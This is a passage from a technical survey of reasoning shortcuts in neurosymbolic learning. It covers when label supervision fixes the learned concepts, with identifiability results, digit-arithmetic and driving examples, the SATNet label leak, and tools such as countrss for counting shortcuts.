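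The proof considers a model that mixes the correct map with some other map. Since there are no deterministic shortcuts, the other map must give the wrong label for at least one combination in the training data. If the model uses only the other map for some images of that combination, it gets their labels wrong. If it splits its probability between the two maps on a single image, extremality implies that it gives the correct label a probability below 1. In both cases, the likelihood is below its maximum.

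If the network can learn any map, the number of shortcuts is zero only when the data contain every combination of concept values and each combination has its own label. Most tasks of interest don't meet this condition, so the theorem is mainly useful as a target. Developers can try to bring the number to zero by changing the rules, the data, the training objective or the extractor.

An experiment by Bortolotti and colleagues shows how much the rule matters. They trained DeepProbLog on pairs of handwritten digits, using the same digit reader for each image. The label was the sum in one task and only whether the sum was odd or even in the other.

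When the data include all pairs of digits, only the correct reading fits the addition task. A reading fits the odd-or-even task if it maps even digits to even digits and odd digits to odd ones, or if it maps even digits to odd ones and odd digits to even ones. There are 2 × 5¹⁰ = 19,531,250 such readings. The F1 scores, out of 100, differ as expected.

| Label | Maps that fit | Label score | Concept score |
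|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1 | 98 | 99 |
| Odd or even | 19,531,250 | 99 | 43 |

### When the assumptions fail

The survey notes that the assumptions hold in many common benchmarks, where handwritten digits are usually legible and addition gives each pair one sum. They are less likely to hold in other tasks. The argument that shared labels don't fix the concepts requires only completeness, while the count and the identifiability theorem require all three assumptions.

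**Ambiguous images.** Ambiguity in the images does not remove the original problem. Suppose a van blocks the camera's view of a crossing, and a pedestrian is behind it half the time. There is no red light, so the car should stop in half of these cases. The correct extractor gives "pedestrian" a probability of 0.5. But a model that gives "red light" a probability of 0.5 and "pedestrian" 0 predicts the label equally well. A model that treats the two as independent and gives each a probability of about 0.29 does too.

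When a pedestrian is hidden behind the van, even the correct extractor is unsure whether one is there. Its α is then no longer the identity, so a difference from the identity no longer proves that a model is wrong. The 2023 proof also assumes that the image contains everything the true concepts could reveal about the label, but here knowing whether there was a pedestrian would reveal more than the image does. A model can then be optimal for the images without predicting the right label for every combination of true concepts, so the formula no longer counts all the optimal models.

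Some rules allow more than one label for the same concepts. For instance, a rule may require the car to stop for red lights and pedestrians but let it stop or go otherwise. Suppose the inference layer gives the two permitted actions equal probability, while the drivers in the data stop at empty crossings 75 percent of the time. With the correct concepts, the model predicts a 50 percent chance of stopping there. If it instead gives a probability of 0.5 to a red light that isn't there, it predicts 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 75 percent, which matches the data.

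In this case the wrong concepts score higher than the right ones, and no deterministic map fits. Marconato and colleagues proved that such mixtures can exist when a combination has several labels, and may be the only optimal solutions. An inference layer that learned how often drivers choose each permitted action would avoid this failure.

Completeness fails if the label depends on something that the concepts leave out. Suppose some drivers in the data stop for a fallen tree, but the only concepts are lights and pedestrians. The true concepts for that scene imply "go", so a model can predict "stop" only by detecting a red light or a pedestrian that isn't there. Training on labels then favors a false concept over the true ones. The identity map no longer fits the data, so the formula's final step of subtracting it is invalid.

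Marconato and colleagues say it is an open and unexplored problem when the true and learned concepts come from different vocabularies, and they expect this mismatch to make shortcuts more common. It may be hard to notice in practice. In 2023, they found that many of the dashcam images labeled "turn left" had negative annotations for the concepts that the rule requires for a left turn. The annotations may be wrong, or drivers may have had reasons that the 21 concepts don't cover. Either way, applying the rules to the recorded concepts doesn't produce the recorded label.

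## Can a network learn digits from sums and other partial labels?

Counting the shortcuts shows which concepts fit the labels perfectly when data are unlimited. A real network trains on a finite sample and still gets some labels wrong, so it also matters how many concepts it can misread while getting only a few labels wrong, which depends on the rule. If a network gets the sum of two digits wrong on 1 percent of random pairs, it misreads at most about 0.5 percent of the digits. If the label is the larger of the two digits, a network with the same label error can misread far more of them.

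### One classifier, k independent items

*On Learning Latent Models with Multi-Instance Weak Supervision* (Wang, Tsamoura and Roth, 2023) studies examples that contain k items, such as images of digits. The items are drawn independently from the same source, and one classifier is used for all of them. The learner sees the items and a label computed from their true classes by a known function. In digit addition, k is 2 and the function is the sum. The label is partial because it narrows down the classes without identifying them.

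The concept risk is the probability that the classifier misclassifies a random item. The label risk is the probability that its predictions give the wrong label for a random example. Training can only measure the label risk, so the question is when a low label risk guarantees a low concept risk.

Whether a network can learn digits from sums and other partial labels depends on a condition called k-unambiguity (Wang and colleagues write M for k). It requires the function to give (c, …, c) and (c′, …, c′) different labels whenever c and c′ are different classes.

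The condition is necessary because a guarantee for all possible data must cover data in which every image shows a 4. If the function gives two 4s and two 7s the same label, a classifier that reads every 4 as a 7 predicts every label in those data correctly while misreading every digit.

The condition is also sufficient. Let e be the probability that a random item belongs to class c and the classifier reads it as c′. Since the items are independent, all k of them show this same error with probability eᵏ. The true classes are then (c, …, c) and the predicted ones (c′, …, c′), so k-unambiguity makes the label wrong. Each kind of misreading therefore adds at least eᵏ to the label risk. With n classes there are n(n − 1) kinds of misreading, and the total is smallest when the errors are spread evenly among them:

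label risk ≥ (concept risk)ᵏ / (n(n − 1))ᵏ⁻¹

The concept risk is therefore at most proportional to the k-th root of the label risk. For pairs of digits, it is at most √(90 × label risk). This is a weak guarantee unless the label risk is tiny. With a label risk of 1 percent, the concept risk can be as high as 95 percent under this bound, and the bound drops below 1 percent only when the label risk is about one in a million.

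The number of training examples needed grows accordingly. Wang and colleagues' bound on how many are enough to bring the concept risk below ε is proportional to n²ᵏ⁻² / εᵏ, multiplied by terms for the flexibility of the classifier and the desired confidence. With ten classes and ε = 0.01, n²ᵏ⁻² / εᵏ is a million for pairs and 10¹⁴ for groups of four. The bound holds even for the least favourable data, so ordinary data may need far fewer examples.

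### Which rules give a guarantee?

Addition does much better than this bound because a single misread digit always changes the sum. Wang and colleagues call a function 1-unambiguous if it has a position where changing the class always changes the label, whatever the other classes are.

If the concept risk is R, the classifier misreads exactly one of two digits with probability 2R(1 − R), and the sum is then wrong. A label risk of 1 percent therefore means that R is either below about 0.5 percent or above 99.4 percent. The bound from k-unambiguity limits R to 95 percent, which rules out the higher range. When a function meets both conditions, the concept risk is at most roughly proportional to the label risk, and the main factor in the number of examples needed falls from n²ᵏ⁻² / εᵏ to 1/ε.

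The table applies both conditions to two-item examples. The results for the maximum and for odd or even sums follow directly from the definitions.

| Label | k-unambiguous | 1-unambiguous | Bound on concept risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of two digits | yes | yes | proportional to label risk |
| Product of two digits | yes | no | proportional to its square root |
| Larger of two digits | yes | no | proportional to its square root |
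| XOR of two bits | no | yes | none |
| Whether the sum of two digits is odd or even | no | no | none |

The product fails the second condition because 0 × 1 and 0 × 2 are both 0. The maximum fails because it depends only on the larger digit, so (9, 1) and (9, 2) have the same label.

Under these rules, the concept risk can equal the square root of the error rate on the partial labels. Suppose 1 percent of digits are 0s and the classifier reads every 0 as a 1 but makes no other mistakes. The concept risk is then 1 percent, but the classifier gets the larger digit of a pair wrong only when both digits are 0s, which happens in 0.01 percent of pairs.

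XOR fails the first condition because two 0s and two 1s both give 0, so the double flip described earlier has a concept risk of 100 percent and a label risk of zero. With three bits, XOR meets both conditions, because three 0s give 0 and three 1s give 1. If the label is only whether a sum is odd or even, two equal digits always give an even sum, so the label can't distinguish one pair of equal digits from another.

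An experiment by Wang and colleagues is consistent with the favourable result for sums. They trained digit classifiers on weighted sums, in which each digit is multiplied by a whole number from one to five. When these weights were known, digit accuracy exceeded 98 percent even with ten digits per example.

Sharing one classifier between the two images helps make this work. If separate networks classify the images, and the data always pair a 1 with a 7, one network can classify its 1s as 7 while the other classifies its 7s as 1, and every sum will still be 8. For separate networks, Wang and colleagues have to assume that no network is wrong almost all the time.

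### Why sums can still fail

In the experiments described earlier, DeepProbLog learned wrong digits from sums. The guarantee doesn't cover those experiments because their pairs were not independent draws. The four-sum task, for example, had no pair of 4s to rule out reading 4 as 9.

If the five digits (0, 2, 4, 6 and 8) were drawn independently, all 25 ordered pairs would eventually appear. One of them is two 4s with the label 8, and a model that reads 4 as 9 would get that sum wrong. Under independent draws, any class c that occurs will eventually appear in the pair (c, c), and k-unambiguity relies on these repeated pairs.

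A small sample can still miss pairs of the same digit. If all digits are equally common, two 4s make up 1 percent of pairs, and a sample of 100 pairs has about a 37 percent chance of containing none. If only 1 percent of digits are 4s, two 4s appear together on average once in 10,000 pairs. Learning from sums often doesn't require repeated pairs, since other combinations also constrain the digits, but learning from the maximum requires the pair (0, 0) to separate 0 from 1.

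### What happens without restrictions on the extractor?

If the network reads the whole input at once, it can assign different digits to the same image depending on which image it is paired with. *Analysis for Abductive Learning and Neural-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (Yang, Wei and colleagues, 2024) examines how inaccurate the learned concepts can then become. It defines knowledge complexity, D, as the average number of concept combinations that an example's label rules out.

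In the driving task with only red lights and pedestrians, the label "go" rules out three of the four combinations and "stop" rules out one. If the four combinations are equally common, a quarter of the scenes have the label "go", so

D = ¼ × 3 + ¾ × 1 = 1.5

The highest possible value is 3, which would require every label to leave just one combination. In general, the maximum is C − 1, where C is the number of combinations. D depends on the data as well as the rule. For example, a sum of 0 rules out 99 of the 100 digit pairs, but a sum of 1 rules out 98, because both (0, 1) and (1, 0) fit.

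Yang and colleagues measure the harm by the shortcut risk, which is the concept loss minus the label loss. The concept loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the extractor gives to the true combination. The label loss is the same average, but with p as the total probability of all combinations that fit the label. They prove that if D is below C − 1 and the extractor can be any function, the shortcut risk has no upper limit.

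The driving rule shows why. When a scene contains only a pedestrian, an extractor can assign probability t to the true combination and 1 − t to "red light only". Both combinations mean "stop", so the label loss is zero. The concept loss for that scene is −ln t, which grows without limit as t approaches zero. It is 4.6 when t is 0.01 and 13.8 when t is one in a million.

The shortcut risk can therefore be infinite even when most concepts are right, because the extractor only has to misread one kind of scene, however rare, with complete confidence. A low shortcut risk can also be misleading, as He and Li point out. For instance, an extractor that always gives each of the four driving combinations a probability of 0.25 has learned nothing, but its shortcut risk is only about 0.82.

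Yang and colleagues also derived upper limits on the expected shortcut risk for restricted extractors. If training keeps the extractor from becoming too confident, or pretraining keeps the probability of wrong concepts low, the expected risk is at most ½ ln(C − D) plus a constant that depends on the restriction. C − D is the average number of combinations that fit a label.

However, D does not depend on how the extractor processes the concepts. XOR of two bits has a higher complexity (2) than the driving rule (1.5). Yet if the extractor reads each concept separately and the data contain every combination, the driving rule allows no deterministic shortcuts, while XOR still allows the shortcut that flips both bits.

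To test the effect of complexity, Yang and colleagues built six versions of digit addition, with 30,000 training examples each. They varied the mix of easy and hard sums, so the average number of digit pairs that fit a sum ranged from 7.4 to 8.8. The table shows digit accuracy for three of the versions, averaged over five runs.

| Digit pairs that fit, on average | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
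|---|---|---|---|
| 7.40 | 22.9% | 33.8% | 39.1% |
| 7.96 | 53.2% | 21.6% | 19.0% |
| 8.80 | 2.8% | 8.9% | 7.2% |

All three methods did worst on the most ambiguous version, but only Logic Tensor Networks got steadily worse as ambiguity increased. Results often varied by 20 percentage points or more between runs. In the last row, the models also got most of the sums wrong, so poor optimisation probably explains part of the low digit accuracy. DeepProbLog's result in the middle row looks more like a shortcut, since it got 93.9 percent of the sums right but only 53.2 percent of the digits.

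### Checking a particular task

The k-unambiguity condition can be stricter than a developer needs, because it allows even for data that contain only one class. Suppose the label is the first digit minus the second. Any two equal digits give 0, so the condition fails. But if the data contain all pairs, the label 9 occurs only for (9, 0). This determines those two digits, and their differences from the other digits determine the rest.

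He and Li (2025), in *A Learnability Analysis on Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, raise the related objection that real rules often don't allow the same concept to fill every position. For example, a row of a Sudoku puzzle never contains two 4s. He and Li instead propose testing the task itself.

He and Li assume that the network already sorts the items into the right groups, such as all 4s in one and all 5s in another, but hasn't learned which name belongs to which group. Each group then becomes a variable whose value is a class name, and each training example becomes a constraint on those variables. The constraints narrow down the possible names, just as extra sums narrowed down the digit readings earlier. He and Li call this a derived constraint satisfaction problem, and they proved that, under their assumptions, the task is learnable if and only if the problem has one solution.

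The number of examples needed for a learnable task follows from the chance of missing a combination. If each of B possible combinations has a probability of at least κ, the chance that N examples miss at least one of them is at most B·e^(−κN). This is below ε when

N > (1/κ) · ln(B/ε)

For 100 equally common digit pairs and ε = 0.01, about 920 examples are enough. This is far below the earlier bounds because the network can already group the images, and the examples are used only to name the groups.

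If there are several solutions, He and Li define the disagreement d as the number of classes whose names differ between solutions. They bound the average concept error by d/L, where L is the total number of classes. The proof assumes that all classes are equally common, so the error can be larger than d/L if the classes whose names differ occur more often than the others.

A test of this labeled each pair of digits with the remainder when their sum is divided by a fixed number. The table shows how many ways of naming the ten digits fit the labels for all pairs.

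| Divisor | Solutions | Disputed digits |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 10 |
| 9 | 2 | 2 |
| 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 16 | 8 |
| 4 | 144 | 10 |
| 2 | 28,800 | 10 |

With a divisor of 9, a model can swap 0 and 9 but must label the other digits correctly. With a divisor of 10, it can shift every digit by 5, so that 0 becomes 5 and 7 becomes 2. The shifts in the two digits add up to 10, which leaves the remainder unchanged. Each task has one wrong solution, but it mislabels two digits in the first task and all ten in the second, so the number of wrong solutions is a poor guide to how many digits a model will get wrong.

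He and Li trained networks on these tasks with handwritten digits, Japanese characters, photographs and house numbers, using five random seeds for each. For ordinary addition and multiplication, concept accuracy was high whenever label accuracy was. When the task left the identity of many digits undetermined, concept accuracy stayed low even with more examples.

They also trained one network on remainders after division by 3 and by 4. Neither task is learnable alone, but together they determine the remainder after division by 12, and only the correct naming of the digits fits both. That network recognised each handwritten digit between 94 and 99 percent of the time. Remainders after division by 2 and by 3 determine only the remainder after division by 6, which leaves eight digits ambiguous.

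The experiments also showed a weakness in the theory, which assumes that groups stay separate. In the task with a divisor of 4, the network merged groups even though He and Li had pretrained it to keep them apart. It read almost all 1s, 5s and 9s as 9, and almost all 2s and 6s as 6. For a divisor of 2, allowing merged groups raises the number of solutions from 28,800 to the 19,531,250 readings calculated earlier for odd and even sums.

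A task that passes the test can still have more than one solution if the network can merge digits. Suppose the label is the larger of two digits and the data contain every pair except (0, 0). If the network must give each digit a different name, the only solution is the correct one. But a network that reads 0 as 1 and every other digit correctly also gets every label right.

On the dashcam task with 21 concepts, He and Li found 74,240 solutions and a disagreement of 15, so the labels can't guarantee that a network learns the right concepts. The four methods they tested ranged in concept accuracy from 0 percent for DeepProbLog to 88.4 percent for a form of abductive learning. A method can therefore learn good concepts on an unlearnable task, but only by relying on something other than the labels and rules. The figures also depend on the implementation. Yang and colleagues measured 57.7 percent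 for DeepProbLog on the same data set.

### Runs and classes with different outcomes

Upreti and Belle (2025), in *Neuro-Symbolic Weak Supervision*, trained models on three functions of two handwritten digits: the sum, the product and the bitwise XOR. Bitwise XOR compares two numbers in binary and gives 1 wherever their bits differ, so 3 and 5 (011 and 101) give 6 (110). Each training example came with three candidate labels, one of which was correct. Over 20 random seeds, their full model averaged about 96 percent label accuracy for every function, and its predicted digits satisfied the rule about 96 percent of the time.

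You can't tell from those scores whether the digits are right. Bitwise XOR is 1-unambiguous but not k-unambiguous, since any two equal digits give 0. If the data contain all pairs, exactly two shared readings fit. One is correct, and the other swaps 0 with 1, 2 with 3, 4 with 5, 6 with 7 and 8 with 9. Two runs that differ only in their random seed could both predict every label perfectly, one with all digits right and the other with all of them wrong. An average over seeds would hide this difference, so a developer would need to check the digit accuracy of each run.

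Within one run, a network can also make more errors on some classes than on others. *Imbalances in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2024) studies this for a classifier that learns digits from pairs labeled only with the larger digit, and proves that the label function can strongly affect how unevenly the classes are learned. Upreti and Belle note that this imbalance can occur even if all classes are equally common.

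When the label is the larger of two digits and all digits are equally common, a label of 0 means both digits are 0, but it occurs in only 1 percent of pairs. A label of 9 occurs in 19 percent. If the classifier misreads a single 0 as 1 and reads the other digit correctly, the predicted label is wrong only when the other digit is also 0, which happens 10 percent of the time. Misreading a single 9 as 8 makes the predicted label wrong 90 percent of the time, whenever the other digit is not 9. Training therefore corrects errors on 9s much more often than errors on 0s.

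Multiplication has a different imbalance, because 19 of the 100 digit pairs have a product of 0, which shows only that at least one digit is 0. Upreti and Belle observed that models trained on products can drift towards reading digits as 0, and they associate this with the failure of 1-unambiguity. With sums, misreading a single digit always changes the label.

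## Does it matter how the logic is built into the model?

Developers can build logic into a model as a probabilistic layer, a training penalty or a fuzzy formula. The choice affects which concepts the model learns, but all three designs allow the same deterministic shortcuts.

### Certain predictions

Suppose a driving model is shown a pedestrian but predicts with probability 1 that the scene contains only a red light. DeepProbLog gives "stop" a probability of 1, because a red light implies it. The semantic loss is −ln 1 = 0, its lowest possible value, because all the probability is on a combination of concepts that fits the label. Logic Tensor Networks give the rule a truth value of 1, because their fuzzy operators agree with ordinary logic when every input is 0 or 1. Abductive learning doesn't revise the concepts, because they already imply the label.

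None of these methods penalizes the mistake. In 2023, Marconato and colleagues showed that any deterministic shortcut for DeepProbLog is also one for the semantic loss and Logic Tensor Networks, if each combination of concepts has only one label. In their survey, Marconato and colleagues conclude that a different architecture is not enough to avoid reasoning shortcuts.

### Uncertain predictions

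The methods can differ when the extractor's output is uncertain. A probabilistic layer does not penalize an even split between "red light only" and "pedestrian only", so training has nothing left to correct.

Logic Tensor Networks use a separate value for each concept, here a = 0.5 for a red light and b = 0.5 for a pedestrian. Their usual operator for "or" gives

a + b − ab = 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.75

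The formula gives a value below 1 when the model is certain of neither a pedestrian nor a red light, so training adjusts the two values until at least one of them reaches 1. It doesn't matter which one, so training rewards certainty rather than correctness. If the model is already certain of a pedestrian, the formula gives 1 whatever the value for the red light, so the model can stay unsure about the light.

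The gap between 1 and 0.75 isn't purely a difference between probability and fuzzy logic. A version of DeepProbLog that predicts each concept independently also gives "stop" a probability of 0.75, because it allows a 25 percent chance that neither concept is present. Fuzzy logics differ among themselves as well. Gödel logic takes the larger value, 0.5. Łukasiewicz logic adds the values and caps the sum at 1, so it accepts this mixture as fully as the probabilistic layer does. (Extremality doesn't rule the mixture out, because it concerns only combinations with different labels.)

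### Satisfying a rule without using it

A rule of the form "if A, then B" is also true when A is false. A model can therefore satisfy the rule by never predicting A, and learn nothing about B. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) call this shortcut satisfaction in *Learning with Logical Constraints but without Shortcut Satisfaction*. It differs from a reasoning shortcut, in which the model predicts the right labels.

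One example is a digit classifier trained without labels for the 6s. A rule is meant to replace the missing labels: if an image turned upside down is a 9, the original is a 6. The network learns 9s from labels, so it could use the rule to learn 6s. But it can also satisfy the rule by not classifying upside-down 6s as 9s.

Existing methods took the second route. Without the rule, the network failed to read 27.4 percent of upside-down 6s as 9s. With the semantic loss, it failed on 97.0 percent and still recognised none of the 6s. DeepProbLog and the other existing methods also got every 6 wrong. Their overall accuracy stayed between 85 and 90 percent because only about a tenth of the digits are 6s.

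To prevent this, Li and colleagues rewrite the rule as "the upside-down image is not a 9, or the original image is a 6". Each half has a cost that measures how far the network is from satisfying it. The cost of the whole rule is

τ₁ · cost(not a 9) + τ₂ · cost(a 6)

where the weights τ₁ and τ₂ are at least 0 and add up to 1. Training adjusts the weights together with the network to reduce the total. If it always worked on the cheaper half, it would usually pick "not a 9", because the labels give the network no reason to predict a 6. Gradual changes in the weights keep both halves in training for longer. Meanwhile, the labeled 9s work against the first half, since an upside-down 6 looks like a 9. A second change sets the importance of the rule from the average size of its violations, so developers don't have to choose a penalty weight by hand.

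With this method, the network recognised 97.7 percent of the 6s and 98.8 percent of all digits. On USPS, a different collection of handwritten digits, it reached 80.2 percent, close to the 82.1 percent achieved by a network trained with labels for every digit.

The method doesn't rule out the vacuous solution, because once the weights have settled, the loss is zero whenever either half of the rule is true. It does change the path that training takes. Marconato and colleagues also object that the method spreads probability over all concepts that satisfy the rules, including wrong ones, and so doesn't directly address reasoning shortcuts.

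### One output for each logical statement

Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, propose linking the network more closely to the logic by making each network output correspond to exactly one logical statement, such as "the upside-down image is a 9". They call this one-to-one grounding. It guarantees that each output has its own place in the rules, but not that the output has the right meaning.

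The method stores the rules in a matrix, with one row per rule and columns for the statements and their negations. The rule about 6s becomes a check for violations: a flag z turns on if the upside-down image is a 9 and the original is not a 6. Training penalises z. Let p be the network's probability that the upside-down image is a 9, and q its probability that the original is a 6. The matrix calculation then gives

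z = max(0, p − q)

To compare this with other methods, Takemura and Inoue used the same small image network in all of them. Each of the 10,000 training examples contained a labeled digit, an unlabeled 6 and an upside-down copy of that 6. They trained for five passes through the data and averaged the results over ten runs. The comparison included NeurASP, which connects a network to a logic solver, and DeepStochLog, which uses probabilistic grammars. The table shows these results beside those of Li and colleagues.

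| Method | Accuracy, Li | 6s recognised, Li | Accuracy, Takemura and Inoue | 6s recognised, Takemura and Inoue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 89.4% | 0% | 88.4% | 0% |
| DeepProbLog | 88.0% | 0% | 87.2% | 0% |
| Semantic loss | 85.5% | 0% | 76.1% | 0% |
| Logic Tensor Networks | – | – | 60.5% | 7.8% |
| NeurASP | – | – | 87.6% | 0% |
| DeepStochLog | – | – | 97.0% | 97.7% |
| Li and colleagues' method | 98.8% | 97.7% | 83.5% | 0% |
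| Matrix method | – | – | 96.7% | 92.3% |

Li and colleagues' method recognised nearly all 6s in one of the two studies and none in the other. The task was nearly the same in both, so the method's success presumably depends on details of training.

Takemura and Inoue argue that their encoding forces each statement to a value near 0 or 1, so that a network can satisfy the rule only by classifying the digit. But their formula doesn't require this, because the flag z is 0 when p and q are both 0.5 and also when p is 0, the vacuous solution.

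The good result may come from how the formula divides the correction between the two outputs. Lowering p by 0.1 reduces z as much as raising q by 0.1. In product logic, which Logic Tensor Networks use, the violation is p(1 − q). If p is 0.2 and q is 0, lowering p by 0.1 halves the violation to 0.1, but raising q by 0.1 only reduces it to 0.18. Training then favours suppressing the 9 over learning the 6. Takemura and Inoue didn't test this explanation, because they compared fuzzy operators only on ordinary digit addition. Product logic did best on that task, with a digit accuracy of 91.7 percent against 88.5 for the matrix method.

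One-to-one grounding can't fully explain the results, because NeurASP has it and recognised no 6s, while DeepStochLog did best without it. Takemura and Inoue acknowledge that explicit grounding alone is not enough. Their own network failed to read 77.7 percent of the upside-down 6s as 9s. When they reversed the task and left the 9s unlabeled, the matrix method recognised 65.6 percent of the 9s and DeepStochLog recognised 96.2 percent.

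### Does one-to-one grounding remove ambiguity?

A second experiment by Takemura and Inoue tests reasoning shortcuts in the strict sense. The task is addition with the digits 0 to 4, and the training data contain only four sums: 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4. The first two sums fix the readings of 0 and 1. The model can read 2, 3 and 4 correctly, but it can also read them as 3, 2 and 3, or as 4, 1 and 2, and still get the last two sums right. Adding 0 + 2 = 2 to the training data fixes the reading of 2, and therefore the readings of 3 and 4.

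The table shows digit accuracy as the amount of data grows. NeurASP appears twice, once with rules that list every valid pair of digits and once with a single arithmetic rule that has the same meaning.

| Method | Four sums | With 0 + 2 | With 0 + 2, 0 + 3 and 0 + 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurASP, listed pairs | 41.1% | 97.4% | 99.3% |
| NeurASP, arithmetic rule | 41.0% | 41.1% | 99.5% |
| Matrix method | 41.1% | 68.3% | 99.5% |
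| Semantic loss | 19.1% | 19.1% | 27.1% |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 19.1% | 19.1% | 19.1% |
| DeepProbLog | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

With four sums, the matrix method and NeurASP appear to have learned shortcuts. About 41 percent of the test images show a 0 or a 1, so a model that reads those two digits correctly and the other three wrongly scores 41 percent. Neither method learned the correct reading, even with one-to-one grounding.

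The lower scores instead come from failed training, although Takemura and Inoue describe them as shortcuts that the methods struggled to escape. Every reading that fits the sums gets 0 and 1 right, so a model that scores 19.1 or 0.2 percent can't have fitted the training data. A model that reads every digit as 0 would score 19.1 percent.

No shortcut remains once the data include 0 + 2, but the matrix method still misclassified almost a third of the digits. Its later improvement therefore came from easier training rather than from resolving an ambiguity. The two versions of NeurASP differ by 56 percentage points on the same data, even though their rules are logically equivalent.

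The methods may also have been given different rules. For the sum 5, the rules that Takemura and Inoue print for the matrix method accept only 2 and 3, in that order, while those for NeurASP also accept 3 and 2, or 4 and 1. They call the printed rules an illustration. If the program used them, the matrix method had extra information about the digits and no shortcuts even with four sums.

The same study also labeled pairs of digits with remainders, as He and Li did. With a divisor of 9, which leaves only 0 and 9 interchangeable, five of the six logic-based methods recognized between 63.5 and 89.5 percent of the digits. The sixth, DeepStochLog, reached 12.3 percent, although it was the best method for the unlabeled 6s. With a divisor of 10, which allows a model to shift every digit by 5, none of the six exceeded 17.8 percent. Training failures probably contribute to these low scores, since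 accuracy would average about 50 percent if models learned the correct and shifted readings equally often.

One-to-one grounding can thus change which solution training finds, but the rules and the data still determine which solutions exist.

### SATNet and the leaked labels

A model can also appear to have solved the grounding problem because its training data contain hidden concept labels, as happened with SATNet on visual Sudoku. The original paper, *SATNet* (2019), reported that the model solved 63.2 percent of the test puzzles.

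In *Assessing SATNet's Ability to Solve the Symbol Grounding Problem*, Chang and colleagues explain how the labels leaked. The model outputs a digit for each of the 81 cells, and training compared all 81 with the solution. On average, about 36 of those cells were given as images. The SATNet layer passes the given cells through unchanged, so the comparison trained the image classifier directly on the correct digit for each image. When Chang and colleagues left the given cells out of the comparison, the classifier never did better than chance, so the model solved no puzzles. The same change had no effect when the puzzles contained symbols instead of images, and SATNet solved 97.6 percent of those puzzles.

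Training was unreliable even with the leaked labels. In a rerun of the original code, training failed completely for eight of ten random seeds, and the average test accuracy was 11.9 percent. Topan and colleagues later stabilised training by correcting an error in the gradient code and changing where the model takes its predictions for the given cells.

Chang and colleagues also built a much easier test, in which the model is given one digit and must learn which of ten outputs matches it. When the image classifier and the SATNet layer had the same learning rate, nine of ten runs failed, and accuracy averaged 19.9 percent. With the logic layer unchanged, reducing the classifier's learning rate a hundredfold raised the average to 96.3 percent, and further changes to the optimiser and the classifier's output function raised it to 99.1 percent.

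To solve visual Sudoku without the leak, Topan and colleagues added a pre-training stage that sorted the digit images into nine groups by appearance. Sudoku's rules treat all digits alike, so SATNet could start learning the rules from unnamed groups. A special loss then used the solutions for the empty cells to match the groups to digit names. This model solved 64.8 percent of the puzzles, compared with 66.5 percent for the stabilised original with leaked labels. However, the method needs about 88 percent of the images to be in the right group, and four of ten grouping runs fell short.

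Later systems replace SATNet's approximate reasoning. In *Neuro-symbolic Learning Yielding Logical Constraints* (2024), the model learns explicit constraints and passes them to an exact solver. Its performance held up on puzzles harder than SATNet's, while a transformer's fell sharply. *Scaling Neuro-symbolic Problem Solving* (2025) describes a model that learns digits and rules together without labels for the given images. Its digit classifier was about 1 percentage point less accurate than those of competing methods, so the model completed far fewer grids correctly. Small errors add up because a puzzle contains many digits. With 36 given digits, a classifier that is 99 percent accurate identifies all of them correctly in about 70 percent of puzzles, compared with about 48 percent for one that is 98 percent accurate.

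## How can shortcuts be detected and concept quality measured?

High label accuracy doesn't rule out a shortcut, so developers need other checks. Before training, they can analyse the rules and the data to find out whether shortcuts exist. After training, they can compare the model's concepts with concept labels or with the concepts of other models.

### Counting shortcuts with a logic solver

Counting shortcuts means checking every possible concept remapping, which is practical by hand only for small tasks. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) introduced countrss, a program that uses a logic solver to do the search.

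The program represents each remapping as a matrix of zeros and ones. In the version below, from the survey by Marconato and colleagues, each row is a value of a true concept and each column is a value of a learned concept. A 1 means the model turns the row's value into the column's value. This matrix describes the driving model that swaps red lights and pedestrians.

| In the scene | Learned: red light | Learned: no red light | Learned: pedestrian | Learned: no pedestrian |
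|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red light | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| No red light | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Pedestrian | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No pedestrian | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

countrss then builds a logical formula with one variable for each cell. The formula requires every true value to have exactly one learned value, and the learned concepts to imply the right label for every combination in the training data. The matrix above satisfies it. A matrix that reads red lights correctly but always gives "no pedestrian" does not, because a scene with only a pedestrian would get the label "go".

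Each solution of the formula is one remapping that fits the data, so the number of solutions equals the number of such remappings. Larger tasks have too many solutions to list, so countrss can pass the formula to ApproxMC, an approximate counter. ApproxMC adds random conditions that each remove about half of the solutions, counts the few that remain, and scales up the result. The estimate is close to the true number with high probability.

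The method makes the same assumptions about images and labels as counting by hand. It also has to restrict the extractor to keep the formula small. If each concept has its own map, 21 yes-or-no concepts need a matrix with 42 rows and 42 columns, or 1,764 cells. A matrix with a row and a column for every combination of the 21 concepts would have over four trillion cells.

Counting only maps in which each learned concept depends on only one true concept misses some shortcuts. In the driving example with only red lights and pedestrians, 27 maps fit the rule, but only two meet this restriction: the correct map and the one that swaps the two concepts. The count excludes the model that records both hazards as a red light, because its red-light output depends on both true concepts.

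Bortolotti and colleagues used countrss to show how the training data affect the count for two simple rules.

| Training data | AND of three bits | XOR of three bits |
|---|---|---|
| All eight combinations | 6 | 24 |
| One example with label 1 | 48 | 192 |
| One example with label 0 | 336 | 192 |

They call these counts the numbers of shortcuts, but each count includes the correct map. The 6 maps for AND are the six ways a model can assign three bits to three positions. XOR allows the same six orders, each combined with any of the four ways to flip an even number of bits. A network that reads each position separately can't reorder the bits, which leaves 1 map for AND and the 4 counted earlier for XOR.

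### One valid mapping or several?

A developer may only need to know whether any shortcut exists. In *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, Takemura, Inoue and Nishino treat this question as a constraint satisfaction problem, much as He and Li do. A mapping φ gives a concept name to each of the network's outputs, such as one output for each kind of digit image. A shortcut is any mapping, other than the intended one, that satisfies every constraint. Their theory considers only one-to-one mappings, which use each name exactly once.

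Their main example has four outputs, n₀ to n₃, which should stand for the digits 0 to 3. There are two constraints:

φ(n₀) + φ(n₃) = 3
φ(n₁) + φ(n₂) = 3

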